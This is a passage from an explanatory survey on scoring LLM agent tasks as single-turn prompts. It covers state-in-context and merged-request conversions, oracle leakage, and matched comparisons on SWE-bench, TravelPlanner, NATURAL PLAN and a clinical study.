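# Scoring LLM agent tasks as single-turn prompts: what the conversion loses and how the results compare

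## Agentic tasks, and what it means to turn one into a single prompt

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Researchers compare LLMs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. In most older benchmarks, the model gives one answer to each question, and that answer is checked. In an agentic task, the model uses tools over several steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Fixing a bug in a code repository is an agentic task when the model has to open the files, edit them and run the tests. Changing a booking in an airline's reservation system is another example.

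An evaluator needs special software to run agentic tasks. Without it, they can convert each task into a single prompt and score the model's single answer. Scoring the converted tasks gives a percentage that looks like the success rate of a full run, but whether the two percentages mean the same thing depends on what the conversion removed.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers, and a customer writes that the shop charged them twice for one order. The model has to list the charges on the account, read the refund policy, check that the extra charge qualifies, issue the refund, and send a confirmation containing the refund number that the payment system returned.

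The model can only write text, so it cannot reach the shop's records itself. Instead, it writes tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. Before the run starts, the model receives its instructions, the customer's message with an account number, and descriptions of five functions. A successful run looks like this, with amounts in dollars.

| Step | Tool call | Result returned to the model |
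|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_charges(customer="C-204")` | `ch_81`: 48.00, 3 March; `ch_82`: 48.00, 3 March; `ch_90`: 12.50, 9 March |
| 2 | `read_policy(topic="refunds")` | Duplicate charges qualify for a full refund within 30 days, once the payment has settled |
| 3 | `check_eligibility(charge="ch_82")` | Eligible; the payment settled on 5 March |
| 4 | `issue_refund(charge="ch_82", amount=48.00)` | Refund accepted, number RF-5519 |
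| 5 | `send_confirmation(customer="C-204", refund="RF-5519")` | Message sent |

After the fifth result the model writes a closing line without a tool call, and the run ends.

The environment is everything the tools read or change, which in this example means the list of charges, the policy document, the record of refunds and the outgoing mail. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment as a system with a hidden state. Each action may change that state, and each observation shows only part of it. In the example, the model sees only the three rows it requested from the shop's database.

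The harness, which some authors call the scaffold, is the software between the model and the environment. It gives the model its instructions and tools, runs its tool calls, returns the results and determines when the run ends. A harness can be very small. The one in *You don't need long context* (2026) lets the model issue one command at a time, appends the command and its result to the conversation, and ends the run when the model issues a designated submission command. Larger harnesses do more. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the work into six parts: presenting observations, managing what the model has in view, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking results and permissions. They define an LLM agent as a model plus a harness, so an agent's score always reflects both.

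The full record of one run, with the model's actions and the observations that came back, is a trajectory. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop that produces it in three equations:

$$\alpha_t=\pi(h_t),\qquad o_t=E(\alpha_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=h_t\oplus(\alpha_t,o_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent's decision function $\pi$ picks an action $\alpha_t$ from the history $h_t$, and the environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$. The harness appends the action and observation to the history ($\oplus$ denotes appending), and the loop repeats. The starting history $h_0$ contains only the task description. In the refund run, $h_3$ contains the customer's message and the first three rows of the table. A single-prompt test has a starting history and one answer, with no observation returned.

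A grader usually scores an agentic task by inspecting the environment afterwards. For the refund, it would look for exactly one new refund, for the right charge and amount, and a confirmation whose number matches the record. The model's own account is weak evidence. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database. The same guide sketches a similar refund test, in which the grader requires an identity check, a refund of at most 100 dollars, a confirmation and a resolved ticket, all within ten turns.

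The best-known benchmark with this structure is τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes it, a simulated user talks to the agent, which must follow a written policy while it queries and changes a database. The agent passes if the final database state is identical to the one correct outcome and a program finds the required information in its replies by matching strings.

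### What a run contains that one answer cannot

In the refund run, the model starts by choosing what to look up. The customer doesn't name a charge or mention a policy, and nothing in the message indicates that a payment has to settle first. Someone who puts the right three facts in a prompt has already made that choice for the model.

The model also has to base its actions on what each step returns. If the third step had returned "payment pending", the correct response would have been to issue no refund and tell the customer to wait. If the first step had shown a single charge of 48 dollars, there would have been no duplicate to refund. A model that gives a single answer has to write it before seeing any of these results, so it can at best list the possibilities.

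Agents also make mistakes during a run and can repair them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for errors and repairs. On two of these, SciCode (writing scientific algorithms) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the computations of published papers), almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Agents that fixed an error partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Those that checked their work with a tool, for instance by writing a test for their own code, were 13 to 87 percent more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and an agent that repaired its mistakes may have been working on an easier task. In a regression that controlled for differences between models, benchmarks and tasks, the odds of success were still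 1.6 times as high with self-correction and 1.9 times as high with checking. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. A test with no tool results can't measure how well a model recovers from failed tool calls.

The environment also changes as the model acts, and the model has to keep track of those changes. Once the fourth step has gone through, a second call to `issue_refund` would pay the customer twice. If the first call had timed out, a careful agent would check whether the refund existed before trying again. Actions have real effects, at least inside the test. Kapoor and colleagues found an agent that bought a flight with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. Some actions also create information. The number RF-5519 does not exist until the shop issues the refund, so any refund number in a one-shot answer is made up.

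Last, the model has to decide when it is finished. If it stops after the fourth step, the customer gets a refund but no confirmation, and if it never stops, it will run until it hits the harness's limit. A single-turn prompt removes this decision because the format ends the task after one answer.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, conclude from losses like these that grading the reply to an agent-style prompt does not measure agentic capability at all. They argue that the capability shows only in a sequence of decisions, the changes that tools make to the environment, and recovery from failures along the way. Even if they are right, a converted score might still predict an agentic one, much as a written driving test might predict who passes the road test, but only experiments can show whether it does.

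### A formal test for "agentic"

Kim and colleagues offer a definition that puts the value of interaction into a number. A task is agentic if

$$\frac{V_{\text{run}}-V_{\text{single}}}{V_{\text{run}}}>\delta$$

where

$$V_{\text{run}}=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)],\qquad V_{\text{single}}=\max_{g}\mathbb{E}[R(g(x))]$$

$V_{\text{run}}$ is the best average success attainable by acting step by step, and $V_{\text{single}}$ is the best attainable with one answer. Here $x$ is an instance of the task, $\tau$ is a trajectory (the sequence of actions and observations in a run), and $R$ measures success. An interactive policy $\pi$ is any way of choosing the next action from the history, and $g$ is any function that maps the task to an answer in a single pass. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over task instances and chance events in the environment. The fraction is therefore the share of the best attainable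 success that is lost without interaction. The threshold $\delta$ depends on the task, and the definition doesn't set its value.

If the best interactive policy succeeds on a set of tasks 90 percent of the time and the best single answer succeeds 30 percent of the time, the fraction is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or about 0.67. If the best single answer instead succeeds 81 percent of the time, the fraction falls to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the tasks would count as agentic only in the first case.

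The term "single pass" is loose, because strictly an LLM makes one pass through its network for every word or piece of a word it writes. In the paper, school mathematics problems count as single-shot even when the model reasons at length before it answers, so the restriction is on feedback from outside the model.

They add three properties that they consider necessary for an agentic benchmark: later actions must depend on earlier observations, important information must stay hidden until the agent requests it, and the agent must revise its approach based on what it learns. The refund task has all three, while MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has none.

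Whether a task is agentic matters for practical conclusions. According to the paper, earlier studies had tested teams of cooperating agents mostly on non-agentic tasks, where adding agents steadily raised the score. But on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every team arrangement the paper tested did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 percent.

They also remark that a task can stop being agentic. SWE-bench, where the task is to fix real bugs in open-source software, may become solvable in one shot as models improve. This doesn't quite fit the formula, which takes the maximum over all possible functions and so doesn't depend on today's models. In practice, nobody can compute that maximum, so an evaluator has to use the best available model instead. The remark then holds, because the best available single answer keeps getting better.

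This does not follow for every task, though. A bug fix is text, and a sufficiently good model might write it from the bug report and a memory of the code. But in the refund task, if the grader requires a matching refund in the database and its number in the confirmation, the best single answer scores zero and the fraction is 1, however capable the model. Conversion avoids this by changing the terms of the formula. Pasting the charges and the policy into the prompt changes $x$, and dropping the refund number from the scoring rule changes $R$. Either change can greatly raise the best single answer's score, but that score is for the altered task.

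### Why evaluators convert tasks anyway

The most common obstacle is that no harness fits every benchmark. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 300 agentic benchmarks, many of them little known because they are so hard to set up. A researcher who wants to use five often has to write a separate program to connect to each one, and may have to start again after switching evaluation frameworks. The four popular benchmarks it compares have little in common in what they require. WebArena needs a private collection of websites on a shared virtual machine, and its designers recommend running the tasks one after another. SWE-bench needs a separate container for every task, with one code repository and its tools inside. OSWorld runs a whole desktop operating system and takes at least 20 gigabytes of memory per agent. GAIA comes as a set of files, and the evaluator must build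 the search engine and document reader that its questions require.

Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one benchmark took up to a person-week before they built a shared harness. They also searched for evaluations other groups had published on nine benchmarks for twelve model settings, where some models appear at more than one level of reasoning effort. Only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the listed models on the same harness. For nine of the twelve settings, the only published SciCode scores came from single prompts with no tools.

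Changing the harness alone can substantially change a model's score on an agentic task, which also affects any comparison with single-prompt scores. This is called the harness effect. Zhu and colleagues describe one small cause: when a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict harness records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call and continues. Some evaluators convert agentic tasks to single prompts because doing so removes much of the harness.

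Agentic evaluations are also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, a little under $2 each. The average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests website navigation. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Their prices are from September 2025 and have since changed, but a run of many steps will still cost more than one reply from the same model.

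Environments are also unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues analysed transcripts from three benchmarks and found at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 percent of the failed tasks. On live websites, the facts also change. Zhu and colleagues cite the example of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions for agents that search the web. Other researchers froze copies of the pages and found that a substantial portion of the original answers had become outdated or inaccessible. Two runs of the same model can therefore give different results only because they took place on different dates. A stored prompt stays the same, so anyone can repeat the test later.

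Some designers use single prompts to isolate one skill. If an agent refunds the wrong charge, the fault may lie in the refund call or in a misreading of the policy two steps before, and the final score does not distinguish them. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) turned successful trajectories into multiple-choice and completion questions that test planning, the next action, and narrower abilities such as locating a bug. They also chose this format because they were testing base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and struggle to carry out a task over many turns, so a full run was hardly an option. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual understanding for agents, tests offline to avoid environment setup and repeated runs and to lower computing costs.

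In their survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) write that tests on fixed data are cheaper and simpler to run and maintain, but generally give a less accurate picture of how a system performs. They give no figure for the loss of accuracy, which is likely to differ from one conversion to another.

### Five ways to convert a task

Five conversions cover most of what evaluators do. Each of them treats the refund differently.

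1. State in context: the evaluator places the contents of the environment in the prompt, so that the charges and the refund policy are already there and the model has nothing to look up.
2. One merged request: the evaluator gathers what the customer would have said over several messages into a single complete request.
3. A full plan without execution: the model writes out all five tool calls in advance, and nobody runs them.
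4. Next-action test: the evaluator shows a recorded partial trajectory, such as the first three rows of the table, and asks only for the following action.
5. Judgement or description in place of action: the model states what the shop should do, or judges whether a proposed refund is correct, and the refund itself never happens.

Each keeps a different part of the run. A next-action test, for instance, still requires the model to react to results, but from somebody else's steps. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the model would have stayed on the recorded path up to that point.

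Real tests often combine several conversions. In one type of *APTBench* question, the model receives a bug report and the files that contain the fault, and must choose which of several code snippets causes the fault. The files supply state in context, and choosing a snippet is a judgement that replaces finding and editing the code.

A converted score is the success rate on tasks rewritten in any of these ways. The agentic score is the success rate when the model carries out the tasks in their environment. Measuring how far the two agree requires a matched comparison, which runs the same models on the same tasks in both formats. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) includes one for the fifth conversion. In one format, the model receives a proposed action and all the evidence needed to judge it. In the other, the model works on the original task interactively.

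## Putting the whole environment into the prompt

The first of the five conversions, state in context, puts the whole environment into the prompt so that the model doesn't have to look anything up. In the refund task, the model would still have to find the relevant lines, draw the right conclusion from them, and answer with the charge to refund and the amount. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that works this way a state-in-context agent.

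The conversion suits environments that consist of text and stay the same until the model acts. A code repository is the usual example. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the contents. The evaluator saves every file in the repository as it stood when someone reported the bug.
2. Rank and cut. The text has to fit into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Evaluators measure this in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the repository is too long, they rank the files by likely relevance and include them in that order until the window is full.
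3. Prompt once. The prompt combines the bug report, the files and instructions for the answer, which is usually a patch (a text stating which lines to change and how).
4. Run the scorer. A program applies the patch to a copy of the repository and runs its tests.

Much of the evidence on this conversion comes from bug fixing because of the fourth step. Both formats end in changed code, so the same tests can score them. The tests still need a working installation of the software, so the evaluator doesn't need the harness but still has to do some of the setup. For the refund, there would be no database record to inspect, and the evaluator would have to compare the model's answer with the expected one.

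### Full, retrieved and oracle contents

The second step largely determines what the test measures. With full contents, the model receives the whole environment. With retrieved contents, a search program selects part of it using only the task description. With oracle contents, the evaluator selects the part using the known solution, for instance by including exactly the files the human fix changed.

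In the refund example, the full contents would be all of the shop's records. A search for "charged twice" might retrieve the customer's charges but miss the refund policy. An oracle prompt might contain only the charge `ch_82` and the paragraph about duplicate charges. A model could then guess which charge to refund because the prompt lists no other. This is oracle leakage, where the choice of contents gives away part of the answer.

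Jiang and colleagues describe the requirement formally. Let $s$ be the full state of the environment and $s_u$ the part needed for task $p$. An agent gathers observations $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ until together they cover $s_u$, or so one hopes. The conversion instead supplies a shortened state $\tilde{s}$ for which

$$s_u\subset\tilde{s}=C_p(s)$$

where $C_p$ is whatever procedure cuts the contents down for that task. Full contents meet the condition trivially, as long as everything the task requires is in the files. Retrieval can break it by dropping a necessary file. Oracle contents bring $\tilde{s}$ close to $s_u$, which leaves the model very little to search through.

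### The first SWE-bench scores

SWE-bench is now known as a test of agents, but its first published scores came from single prompts. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 bug reports and feature requests collected from 12 Python repositories. The repositories averaged 438,000 lines of code, far more than the models of the time could take in, so each model received a selection of files.

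In the retrieved version, the files were ranked with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. Claude 2, the best model in the original test, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks with this version. With the oracle files, meaning those that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8 percent. When the prompt included only the changed lines from those files and 15 lines on either side, the score rose to 5.9 percent.

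Search failures account for part of the difference. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, BM25 found all of the changed files for about 40 percent of the tasks and none of them for almost half. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the changed files that BM25 found from 30 to 51 percent, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96 to 1.22 percent, perhaps because the faulty file was harder to find in a longer prompt.

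Jimenez and colleagues included the oracle version only for analysis. It is unrealistically easy in one respect, because an engineer doesn't know in advance which files need changing. It can also leave out necessary context, because the changed files don't always show how the rest of the code behaves.

The form of the answer also mattered. With BM25, only 43 percent of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code. Asking for complete rewritten files instead of patches lowered its oracle score from 4.8 to 2.2 percent.

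### Whole repositories in one prompt

Context windows then grew quickly. Jiang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts two million tokens, to test whether one long prompt could replace an agent's search. They took the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts had checked.

Even two million tokens were enough for the complete repository in only 21.2 percent of the tasks. Removing comments, test files and files in other programming languages raised that to 85 percent. For the rest, the model first ranked files and folders using the bug report and the directory tree, and the prompt included as many as would fit. For 98.8 percent of the tasks, the prompt contained the files that needed changing. The procedure therefore came close to providing the full contents without using the solution, although the ranking required an extra call to the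 model.

The main prompt asked the model to reason about where the bug was, copy the relevant code exactly, reason about the repair, and then write a patch. The patch had to quote the old lines and give their replacements, so the model didn't have to count line numbers.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with two systems that use more software around the model. Agentless takes the model through fixed stages of locating the bug, repairing it and checking the patch. CodeAct, an agent from the open-source project OpenHands, chooses its own actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

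| Model | Contents in the prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6 | 45.2 | 58.0 |

Both Gemini models did best with the long prompt, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best as an agent, by more than nine points. Claude's context window was too small for whole repositories, so Gemini 1.5 Pro read the long prompt and chose six files, and Claude wrote the patch from those. In a separate check of this selection step, a single call to Gemini picked the wrong files for 75 of the 500 tasks. Some of Claude's shortfall may therefore come from Gemini's choices rather than from the conversion.

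The low agentic scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro also need careful interpretation. Agentless at first solved only 11 percent with this model because its software could not parse many of the replies. After Jiang and colleagues adapted it, it solved 32 percent. They did not similarly adapt CodeAct, which solved 18.8 percent with Gemini, compared with 30 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lower score may reflect a poor match between model and harness more than the value of acting step by step.

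For the scores in the first column, the model wrote eight patches per task rather than one. The software then ran the repository's existing tests and newly generated tests meant to reproduce the bug, and picked the patch to submit by majority vote. Agentless was also allowed eight patches, but Jiang and colleagues report no such selection for CodeAct.

Given the long prompt without this selection, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32 percent of a random 100 of the 500 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51 percent. These are better estimates of what a single answer achieves, though with 100 tasks each has a standard error of about five points. Removing the selection does not seem to have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored six points lower than it did with selection on the full set, but the different sample of tasks could account for that.

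### What the long prompt depends on

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On the same 100 tasks, removing the request for step-by-step reasoning cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 32 to 9 percent, so an evaluator who used a plain prompt would have concluded that the conversion fails. Leaving out the instruction to copy the relevant code lowered the score to 28 percent, and keeping the comments in the files lowered it to 27. These last two drops are small enough to be chance, but the drop to 9 percent is not.

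The position of the relevant files may matter too. In prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32 percent of the tasks when the files to be changed came first, 28 percent when they were in random places and 26 percent when they came last. In another experiment, these files always came first, and the score fell from 39 to 31 percent as the other code after them grew from 100,000 tokens to a million. Both experiments used the known solution to place the files, so the results show how the model handles long text but are not realistic test scores.

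The conversion also doesn't always save money. The long-prompt method cost an average of $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. The converted prompt makes the model process the whole repository, most of which has nothing to do with the bug, while an agent reads only the files it opens. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the cost would fall to about $0.73 if the provider stored the processed repository and reused it for later questions. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified use slightly different versions of each repository, so a benchmark run would not get the full saving.

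### A model that solved nothing in one shot

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result on 100 tasks from the same benchmark. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 31 percent of the tasks when run in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that SWE-bench also uses to compare models. It solved none when given the tasks as single prompts of 64,000 tokens.

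Raju and colleagues put every file that the human fix had changed into the prompt and padded it with pieces of repository code ranked by BM25, so a failed search could not explain the result. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, solved 7 percent of the tasks in this format. They did not run it as an agent, and they did not give the long prompts to two other models that they tested as agents, so the only matched comparison is for GPT-5-nano.

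Many of the answers could not be used as patches. Some named files that did not exist in the repository, and others had the wrong line numbers in the header that specifies where a change goes. Raju and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reason effectively enough to debug at the scale of a repository in one long prompt.

That conclusion is too broad. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, solved 39 percent of its tasks from prompts of 100,000 tokens, so a length of 64,000 tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The two studies differ in at least four other ways.

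The models are the most obvious difference. GPT-5-nano is small, and small models may cope especially badly with long prompts. Its agentic runs mostly stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. Raju and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in length may only mean that harder bugs take longer.

The patch format could also account for much of the gap. Jiang and colleagues let the model quote the lines to be replaced, while Raju and colleagues used patches with line numbers, which a model can easily get wrong even when it has found the right repair. An agent would get an error message after a malformed edit and could try again. The jump from 11 to 32 percent in Agentless shows how much the handling of a model's output can affect its score. We can't tell from a score of zero how many of GPT-5-nano's repairs were sound apart from their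 format. Reporting the share of patches that apply, as Jimenez and colleagues did, would at least separate malformed patches from wrong repairs.

Sampling explains less of the results, because although choosing among eight patches raised the headline figures of Jiang and colleagues, their models still solved 32 and 51 percent of tasks without it.

Reasoning remains a possible cause. Raju and colleagues do not describe a prompt that asks the model to locate, copy and repair the code step by step. When Jiang and colleagues removed the request for reasoning from their prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell to 9 percent, close to Qwen3-Coder's 7 percent.

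Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that scores depend on more than the choice of model. Raju and colleagues cite LongSWE-bench, a benchmark with a similar setup, on which Gemini solved 22 percent of the tasks, the most of any closed model. Jiang and colleagues got about 51 percent with the same model. The tasks and prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but a model can evidently look strong or weak at single-prompt bug fixing depending on how the evaluator converts the tasks.

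Neither study isolates the effect of interaction. To do that, an experiment would have to keep the model, the tasks, the patch format and the number of attempts the same, and change only whether the model could use tools.

### What the files leave out

Jiang and colleagues defend the conversion by arguing that only some tasks need interaction. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to explore because nobody can give it the building as text, but in a bug-fixing task the whole repository is available from the start. They call such a repository a fully observable environment and argue that the tools for exploring it only make up for the limits of earlier models.

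The argument holds for the files, but a repository doesn't contain the results of running its code. An agent can run the program, see where it crashes, change a line and run it again. A model with only the files has to predict what the program would do. Even the method of Jiang and colleagues relies on execution, because it uses tests to choose among the eight patches.

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information helps. They ran agents in a simple harness and added five kinds of facts from the known solution to the starting prompt: the places to edit, the function calls that the human fix used, a trace of the calls that led to the error, the existing tests that had to keep passing, and the tests that reproduced the bug. The tests that reproduced the bug helped most on every benchmark, ahead of the places to edit. Li and colleagues suggest that bug reports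 are often ambiguous, while a failing test shows the agent precisely what is wrong.

These experiments also show how much oracle leakage can raise scores. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 43.6 percent of the tasks when given the edit locations and the function calls to use. Given the edit locations and the reproduction tests, it solved 64.9 percent. When the prompt included all five kinds of information, the success rate was at least 97 percent for all four pairings of model and benchmark tested. All of these agents kept their tools, so the results measure the value of the information, not the effect of removing interaction.

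The gains are smaller when a model has to find the facts without seeing the solution. In a further experiment on 100 tasks from each benchmark, a stronger model searched for the same facts and passed them to a weaker one. Knowing where to edit added 6 to 12 percentage points, and tests for reproducing the bug added 24 to 28. An evaluator who takes these facts from the solution removes work that an agent would have to do and might get wrong.

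Agentic tests can leak the answer too, because the repository's history may include the human fix and an agent with a command line could read it. In its own runs, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access, as described on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Planning with the facts supplied

Sometimes an evaluator supplies the facts because looking them up is not the skill under test. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) measures planning without an environment for tool use. Its prompts contain results the researchers had already collected from Google Flights and Google Maps, along with generated calendars. The benchmark has 1,600 tasks on planning a trip, 1,000 on meeting friends around a city and 1,000 on finding a time for a work meeting. A program extracts the plan from the model's answer and checks whether it is identical to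 the one stored solution.

In 2024 the best scores were 34.8 percent on trip planning, 47.0 percent on meeting friends and 48.9 percent on calendar scheduling. No model solved more than 5 percent of the ten-city trips. Since the prompt contained all the necessary facts, poor searching could not have caused these failures.

Newer models solve most of the benchmark. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Gemini 3 Flash, with no additional planning software, solved 98.4 percent of the trip-planning tasks, 84.4 percent of the tasks about meeting friends and 93.0 percent of the calendar tasks. They describe the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems.

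GPT-5.4 solved more than 80 percent of the other two kinds of task but only 5.3 percent of the trips. After inspecting the tasks by hand, La Malfa and colleagues attributed the poor trip scores to the way the stored solutions count travel days. One of the published examples asks for 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, all within 14 days. The stays add up to 16 days, so the plan works only if each of the two flight days counts for both cities. OpenAI's models tended to count a travel day only for the departure city. A low score can therefore come from a difference in how days are counted, which an agent could have resolved by asking a real traveller.

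NATURAL PLAN has no version with tools, so its results can't show how much the supplied facts helped. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents both with tools and with the facts supplied. Its 1,225 requests are for trips of three, five or seven days, with a budget and sometimes other wishes, such as a type of food or a room that allows pets. In the tool-using mode, the agent searches a database of about four million records for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a plan. In the "sole-planning" mode, the prompt already contains the relevant records. A plan passes only if it meets every requirement.

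GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6 percent of the 1,000 test requests when it used tools and 4.4 percent when it received the records and answered directly. The gap in percentage points was wider on individual requirements. The share of stated wishes and budgets that its plans met rose from 10.5 percent with tools to 44.3 percent with the records supplied, and the share of plans that kept entirely to places and flights in the database rose from about a third to roughly three quarters.

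The agent's searches explain much of this. For a seven-day trip, a complete plan required four flight searches on average, but the agent saved the results of only 0.8. It then left out details or made them up. It also repeated failed searches, often with the wrong dates, despite the error messages. The sole-planning mode doesn't reveal these weaknesses because it requires no searching.

The mode also has a clear case of oracle leakage. Xie and colleagues took the destination cities from plans written by human annotators. On the longer trips, choosing two or three cities with workable connections is part of the task, but the converted prompt already included those cities. The share of plans with a sensible route between cities rose from around half to 99 percent. It is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the overall gain came from the chosen cities and how much from having the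 records at hand.

More information did not improve every part of the plans. Some hotels require a minimum number of nights, and GPT-4 Turbo's plans met this requirement 29 to 37 percent of the time in the sole-planning mode, depending on the difficulty of the request, compared with 46 to 51 percent with tools. Researchers still use both modes, including in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026).

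### When looking things up works better

A model can score higher as an agent than when its prompt supplies all the facts, even though the agent has to find them itself. The earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5-nano are evidence of this, as is a test from medicine. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) examined whether models change their advice on cancer treatment when a fact in the patient's record changes.

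To compare the formats, Turk used 100 pairs, each made up of a case and a change to the patient's surgical history. A change might, for example, delete the record of an operation to remove the tumour, which should affect the timing of other treatment. Rules written in advance specified how the advice ought to change. A language model judge gave 1 point if the tested model changed its advice correctly, half a point if it acknowledged the new fact but kept the same advice, and 0 otherwise.

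In the single-prompt format, the model received the patient's record as text. In the agentic format, it started without it and had a tool for reading any of ten sections, such as procedures or medications. The average scores were as follows.

| Model | Record in the prompt | Sections fetched by tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.070 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5 | 0.065 | 0.235 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
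| Grok 4.20 | 0.170 | 0.230 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Five of the six models did better when they had to fetch the information, and their ranking changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from fourth place to first, while GPT-5.4-mini fell from second to fifth. GPT-5.4 read much the same sections as the others, but its score did not change. An evaluator with only the single-prompt scores would have picked Grok 4.20 as the most responsive model and missed most of what Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do.

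These scores measure responsiveness to a change, not the quality of the treatment advice. Some of the changes also made no medical sense. Three medical annotators reviewed 49 altered surgical histories, and 29 drew an objection from at least one annotator, for instance because the change added a curative operation for a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly ignored such an entry would score 0. These flawed changes lower the scores in both formats, so they can't easily explain why five models did better with the tool.

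The tool may not account for all of the gain, though. In the single-prompt format, the model summarised the record before making its recommendations, and a summary can easily omit an important detail. The agent received the record in separate sections of limited length, with a different style of prompt. Turk proposes a control that would give each model, in a single prompt, exactly the passages it had fetched as an agent. If the gain remained, it would be due to the shorter and better organised text, and an evaluator could get it without tools.

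## Merging a conversation with a user into one complete request

In many tasks, only the user knows some of the necessary information and reveals it gradually, so putting the environment's state in context does not supply it. The second conversion puts all of this information into one message.

The refund run shown earlier began with an unusually helpful customer, who described the problem and gave an account number straight away. Suppose the first message says only that something is wrong with a bill. The model asks for the account number, and the customer gives C-204. It finds two charges of 48 dollars on 3 March and asks whether the customer placed two orders, but there was only one. The model offers store credit or a refund to the card. The customer picks store credit, then has second thoughts and wants the refund. An evaluator can turn all this into a single request:

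> My account is C-204. You charged me 48 dollars twice on 3 March, but I placed only one order. Please refund the second charge to my card.

Merging the conversation into one request usually takes little work. In benchmarks such as τ-bench, a second language model simulates the customer by following written instructions included with each task. The evaluator only has to rewrite those instructions as a message.

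The model that receives the merged request doesn't have to notice that the account number is missing or ask for it. It also doesn't have to drop the store credit after the customer's correction, because the request leaves out the abandoned choice. Nor does it have to guide the customer through any steps. If the shop let customers confirm refunds only in its phone app, the model in the conversation would have to explain where the button was and find out whether the customer had pressed it. Without a customer, the evaluator must either let the model operate the app or leave out that step.

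Some of the customer's replies also depend on what the model finds, such as a payment that hasn't settled. A merged request can cover that case only by including the reply in advance, such as "if the payment hasn't settled yet, I'll wait". This tells the model about an obstacle it should have discovered itself, which is another form of oracle leakage.

Merging the conversation leaves the tools in place, so the evaluator needs another conversion to make a single-prompt test, such as putting the charges and the refund policy into the prompt.

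### The same instructions, whole and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how much worse models perform when a request is spread over a conversation. The study did the reverse of merging and turned complete instructions into conversations. It used 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering Python functions, database queries, tool calls, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries. A language model split each instruction into pieces, called shards, and two of the researchers checked the result. The first shard states the general aim, and each of the others adds one detail. In the refund example, the first shard might be "I want my money back for a charge", followed by the account number, the date, and the fact that there was only one order.

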